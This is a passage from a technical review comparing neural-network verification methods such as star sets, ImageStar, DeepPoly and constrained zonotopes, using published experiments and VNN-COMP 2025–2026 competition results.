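A year later, Tran and colleagues tested ImageStars on three convolutional digit classifiers and 100 correctly classified images. An attacker may darken every pixel brighter than a threshold to any value between zero and δ times its original value. The table shows the results for a threshold of 240 out of 255, which affects about 25 of the 784 pixels on average.

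| Network | δ | DeepPoly proved | ImageStar proved | DeepPoly time | ImageStar time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 0.005 | 72% | 73% | 18 s | 26 s |
| Small | 0.015 | 65% | 71% | 54 s | 119 s |
| Medium | 0.005 | 69% | 90% | 302 s | 103 s |
| Medium | 0.015 | 38% | 88% | 3,148 s | 2,462 s |
| Large | 0.005 | 81% | 99% | 1,872 s | 123 s |
| Large | 0.015 | out of memory | 99% | – | 1,523 s |

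The advantage is much larger than in the 2019 test. When δ was tripled on the medium network, DeepPoly lost almost half of its proofs, while ImageStar lost two. Zonotopes proved nothing on any of the three networks.

The running times are a less reliable comparison of the methods, because Tran and colleagues re-implemented both competitors in NNV. The 16-fold average speedup over DeepPoly on the large network is therefore relative to NNV's version of DeepPoly. On one image, the zonotope method took 93 seconds, ImageStar 0.74 and DeepPoly 0.3, although zonotopes need no LP solver and were by far the fastest on ACAS Xu. Tran and colleagues attribute the slowness to the many variables that the zonotope method adds. The shapes of the relaxations explain which method proves more, but the size of the gap may also depend on how NNV implemented the other methods.

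The same paper analyses VGG16 and VGG19, two much larger classifiers of colour photographs. VGG16 has 138 million parameters. The input sets were tiny. To build each one, Tran and colleagues took a photograph of a bell pepper and an altered copy that fools the network, moved 96, 97 or 98% of the way from the original to the copy, then let the position vary by one or two ten-millionths of the distance. ImageStar and DeepPoly verified the same share of the 20 photographs, 85% on VGG16 and 95 to 100% on VGG19, usually in almost the same time.

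Such a set is a short line segment, so its star set has one predicate variable. Each first-layer neuron can cut the segment at most once, and k cuts make at most k + 1 pieces, which probably explains why even the exact method finished. For one photograph on VGG16, the exact method took about 64 seconds, compared with 60 for the approximate method. On VGG19, the exact method took between 67 and 1,770 seconds. At 98% of the way, it found an image that VGG19 classifies as a strawberry, while the approximate method returned "unknown".

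Tran and colleagues conclude that the size of the input set affects verification more than any other factor, and that all methods, including their own, scale to large networks only when the input set is small. The VGG results support this conclusion well, but they are only weak evidence that star sets can verify large image classifiers in general.

### Changing the weights instead of the image

Star sets also outperformed an earlier method, Certificated-Robust, in the ModelStar test by Tumlin and colleagues. When the weights of one layer could vary by 0.2%, star sets verified 69 of 100 classifications, while Certificated-Robust verified 13. The network has five hidden layers, ranging from 1,024 down to 256 neurons. Both methods over-approximate, so the remaining classifications are undecided.

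Certificated-Robust propagates intervals, so comparing it with ModelStar is another comparison between boxes and star sets. For a fixed image, independent changes to a layer's weights make each neuron in that layer vary independently. The possible inputs to the layer's ReLUs therefore form a box, which interval arithmetic also finds exactly. ModelStar's advantage must come from later layers, which combine these neurons, because the interval method does not track how their outputs depend on each other.

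Tumlin and colleagues tested changes of 0.05, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4%, which correspond to rounding the weights to 10, 9, 8 and 7 bits. ModelStar proved at least as many classifications as both earlier methods in every test. Those methods need the same bound for a whole row or matrix of weights, so the test used one bound per layer, although ModelStar can give each weight its own. The figures of 69 and 13 are for one layer at one level of change. Tumlin and colleagues present their experiments as demonstrations of feasibility.

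### Three representations in one program

All these experiments measure what a method can prove in a single pass. A complete verifier can split the problem and try again, so a fast, loose method may eventually prove as much as a slow, tight one. Lemesle, Lehmann and Le Gall (2025), in *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT*, tested this in PyRAT, a verifier developed at the French research organisation CEA. It supports both plain zonotopes and constrained zonotopes, which use the same triangle relaxation as the star method. Because both run in the same program with the same splitting procedures, this is one of the fairest comparisons available.

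PyRAT finds ranges for constrained zonotopes without an LP solver. To bound an output from below, it subtracts a multiple λ ≥ 0 of each constraint's left-hand side, which is never negative, and applies the zonotope formula to what remains. In the one-input example, the zonotope rule gives y = 0.25x + 0.25 + 0.25ε, and the constraint h1 ≥ 0 becomes 0.5x + 0.25 + 0.25ε ≥ 0. Subtracting λ times the constraint leaves

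(0.25 - 0.5λ)x + (0.25 - 0.25λ)(1 + ε)

If λ is between 0 and 1, the second term is never negative, so y ≥ -|0.25 - 0.5λ|. Setting λ = 0 gives the plain zonotope's bound, -0.25, and λ = 0.5 gives the exact minimum, 0. Every choice of multipliers gives a valid bound, and PyRAT searches for good ones by gradient steps, much as α-CROWN tunes its slopes.

Lemesle and colleagues also tested hybrid zonotopes, which have additional coefficients that can only be -1 or 1. Each combination of values gives one constrained zonotope, so k such coefficients can describe a union of 2^k sets. A single hybrid zonotope can therefore represent the exact reachable set, which the exact star method stores as a list of stars. The final check becomes the hard step, because it requires a solver that can handle both continuous and two-valued variables.

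The table shows the results on the 186 ACAS Xu instances, with one thread and a limit of 116 seconds per instance.

| Method | Proved | Refuted | Undecided | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zonotopes, single pass | 4 | 13 | 169 | 27 s |
| Constrained zonotopes, single pass | 42 | 13 | 131 | 137 s |
| Zonotopes, splitting the input | 133 | 45 | 8 | 3,377 s |
| Constrained zonotopes, splitting the input | 138 | 47 | 1 | 2,921 s |
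| Constrained zonotopes, splitting neurons | 83 | 42 | 61 | 11,022 s |
| Hybrid zonotopes | 14 refuted, 22 proved | – | 150 | 18,184 s |

With input splitting, the more precise constrained zonotopes settled seven more instances than plain zonotopes, in less total time. The totals appear to include timeouts, since 150 undecided instances at 116 seconds each would account for most of the hybrid zonotopes' 18,184 seconds. Without the timeouts, plain zonotopes took about 2,450 seconds for 178 instances and constrained ones about 2,800 for 185. The gain therefore comes from the hard instances, and plain zonotopes may well be just as fast on the others. On LinearizeNN, an easier benchmark with four inputs, both settled all 60 instances, plain zonotopes in 123 seconds and constrained ones in 192.

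A smaller test used a network with three hidden layers of 25 neurons that detects broken mooring lines on offshore platforms. One pass took about 0.006 seconds with plain zonotopes and 0.03 with constrained ones, so constrained zonotopes had to reduce the number of passes about fivefold to break even. With input splitting, they reduced it threefold, from 14,124 to 4,576, and the total time rose from 95 to 140 seconds. Splitting neurons instead took 2,300 passes and again 95 seconds. Hybrid zonotopes took 6 seconds on this network, but they could not handle the number of unstable neurons in ACAS Xu.

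The tighter relaxation has a clearer advantage on images. Of 100 properties of a classifier with 2.5 million parameters, a single pass proved none with plain zonotopes and 8 with constrained zonotopes. Splitting the input proved no more, because there are too many pixels, but splitting neurons raised the count to 32.

Tumlin and colleagues provide a similar comparison for NNV, on properties 3 and 4 of 20 ACAS Xu networks. The approximate star method proved 10 instances of property 3 and 9 of property 4. The relaxed version, set to 50%, proved one of each and reduced the average time only from 0.69 and 0.90 seconds to 0.30. But on a benchmark of controllers trained by reinforcement learning, both versions proved 32 of 50 properties. The exact method reached its 900-second limit on 9 ACAS Xu instances of property 3 and 8 of property 4. This is odd because in 2020 it needed only 1,371 seconds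 for property 3 on all 45 networks, so the settings of the newer run may not have suited it.

The same paper compares NNV's relaxed stars with the DeepPoly implementation in MathWorks' AI Verification Library, on a small residual network for classifying digits. Both proved all 25 images robust at every perturbation size. DeepPoly took about 10 seconds whether each pixel could change by 1 or by 8 grey levels, while NNV's time rose from 6 to 35 seconds. This is expected because DeepPoly does much the same calculation for any perturbation, while a larger one makes more neurons unstable, so NNV has to solve more and larger LPs.

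### The competitions

Most of the comparisons so far come from developers of one of the methods being compared. The organisers of the annual VNN-COMP competition run every tool themselves, on machines of equal cost, with settings chosen by each team. Kaulen and colleagues report that NNV came fifth and nnenum sixth of seven tools in 2025, and that an alternative scoring scheme would have swapped them.

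Thirteen tools took part in 2026. A correct answer earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 150, and "unknown" or a timeout earned nothing. Speed mattered only for staying within the time limit. For each of the 24 regular benchmarks, the organisers then converted each tool's points to a percentage of the best tool's, so the maximum score per benchmark was 100. The table combines results Ladner and colleagues report for the three tools built around star sets and the top three tools.

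| Tool | Place | Total score | ACAS Xu solved | CIFAR-100, proved + refuted | TinyImageNet, proved + refuted | VGG16 proved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1 | 2,344.0 | 100% | 127 + 33 | 139 + 38 | 18 |
| Vibecheck | 2 | 2,278.6 | 100% | 125 + 33 | 139 + 39 | 16 |
| PyRAT | 3 | 1,813.6 | 100% | 88 + 31 | 75 + 35 | 15 |
| NNV | 5 | 1,149.5 | 95.2% | 93 + 12 | 80 + 10 | 0 |
| n2v | 8 | 984.5 | 63.4% | 0 + 32 | 0 + 35 | 0 |
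| nnenum | 11 | 489.3 | 98.4% | not entered | not entered | 0 |

The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks use small colour photographs and networks with 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters, and each has 200 instances. The VGG16 benchmark has 18 instances and an effective input dimension of about 150,000, whereas the line segments in the ImageStar paper had a dimension of one.

On ACAS Xu, star-based tools still solve a competitive number of instances, though their times are not always competitive. On the first 45 instances, where the property always holds, PyRAT took 1.1 to 2.8 seconds per instance, nnenum took 1 to 78 seconds, and NNV took at least 19 seconds and failed to solve one. NNV and nnenum solved every instance of two other benchmarks, LinearizeNN and a set of small convolutional networks that predict the remaining life of aircraft equipment.

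### How much of the ranking is due to star sets

The three star-based tools share a representation, so the large differences between their results must have other causes. On ACAS Xu, nnenum solved 98.4% of the instances and n2v 63.4%. On the CORA benchmark, a set of fully connected image classifiers with a short time limit, n2v solved 80.6%, NNV 57.8% and nnenum 12.2%. nnenum did badly there because it found only one of the 127 known violations, while n2v found 126. It still proved the most properties, 21 compared with 19 for n2v and none for NNV.

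How a tool searches for violations has little to do with how it represents sets. NNV tests a fixed number of sample inputs, which works on ACAS Xu but not on images with thousands of pixel values. On CIFAR-100, it refuted 12 properties, while SuperSimple, a deliberately minimal tool with a standard gradient-based search, refuted 33. With SuperSimple's search, NNV would have scored about 79 on that benchmark instead of 66.

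A tool also scores nothing on a benchmark it does not enter or whose layers it does not support. nnenum scored on 11 of the 24 benchmarks and NNV on 19, so nnenum's low total partly reflects narrow coverage. The star methods in nnenum and NNV run on ordinary processors, but hardware does not seem to be the deciding factor. PyRAT came third in 2025 without a GPU, on the same type of machine as nnenum, and third again in 2026 with a GPU.

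One benchmark suggests a weakness in how the star-based tools search for proofs. It encodes random logical formulas as networks with up to 100 inputs. The property is violated in 50 cases and holds in the other 50. NNV and n2v found all 50 violations but proved none of the true properties, and nnenum proved 3. CORA proved all 50 true properties with zonotopes, which are looser than star sets. Its methods for splitting the problem and narrowing the input set evidently mattered more than the tightness of each set.

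### Wrong answers and probabilistic ones

The organisers penalised 58 of nnenum's answers, 54 of them on safeNLP, a benchmark of small networks that classify sentences. nnenum solved 77.9% of safeNLP's 1,080 instances, but the penalties reduced its score to 2.9. On ACAS Xu, a single penalty lowered its score from 98.4 to 90.3. Without penalties, nnenum would have scored about 617 in total and still placed eleventh. Penalties affected NeuralSAT more. It came fourth, but would have overtaken PyRAT without its 94 penalties. NNV, n2v, PyRAT and Vibecheck received no penalties.

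The organisers penalise missing or invalid counterexamples as well as false proofs, so a penalty does not necessarily mean that a tool "proved" something false. The tool Agate received 955 penalties, and its developer attributes invalid counterexamples to a last-minute bug in the code that writes them out. If a tool wrongly reports that a property holds, the error goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a valid counterexample. The tool ACT got full marks for reporting that all 200 properties in a vision-transformer benchmark hold, although no other tool could settle more than 123.

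NNV's results on the larger image networks need particular caution because its probabilistic mode also returns "holds". Tumlin and colleagues say that such a verdict has a stated confidence level and that the computed set may omit some outputs. The competition tables do not separate these verdicts from sound proofs. They credit NNV with 93 proofs on CIFAR-100 and 80 on TinyImageNet, more than PyRAT on both, while n2v, which uses the same kinds of star sets, proved nothing on either. In PyRAT's own test on a CIFAR-100 network, a single pass with the equivalent relaxation proved only 8 of 100. Many of NNV's 173 proofs may therefore be probabilistic, so they are poor evidence of what star sets can prove on such networks.

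### Vibecheck

Vibecheck comes from the same university group as nnenum. Its developers built it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's AI coding agent, and in its first year it came second with 97% of the winner's score. They say it combines star sets with bound propagation, zonotopes, tuned slopes, a mixed-integer solver and branch and bound on a GPU. Its ranking shows that star sets can be part of a leading verifier. How much they contribute is unclear, because the competition report does not include a run on the same instances with star sets switched off.
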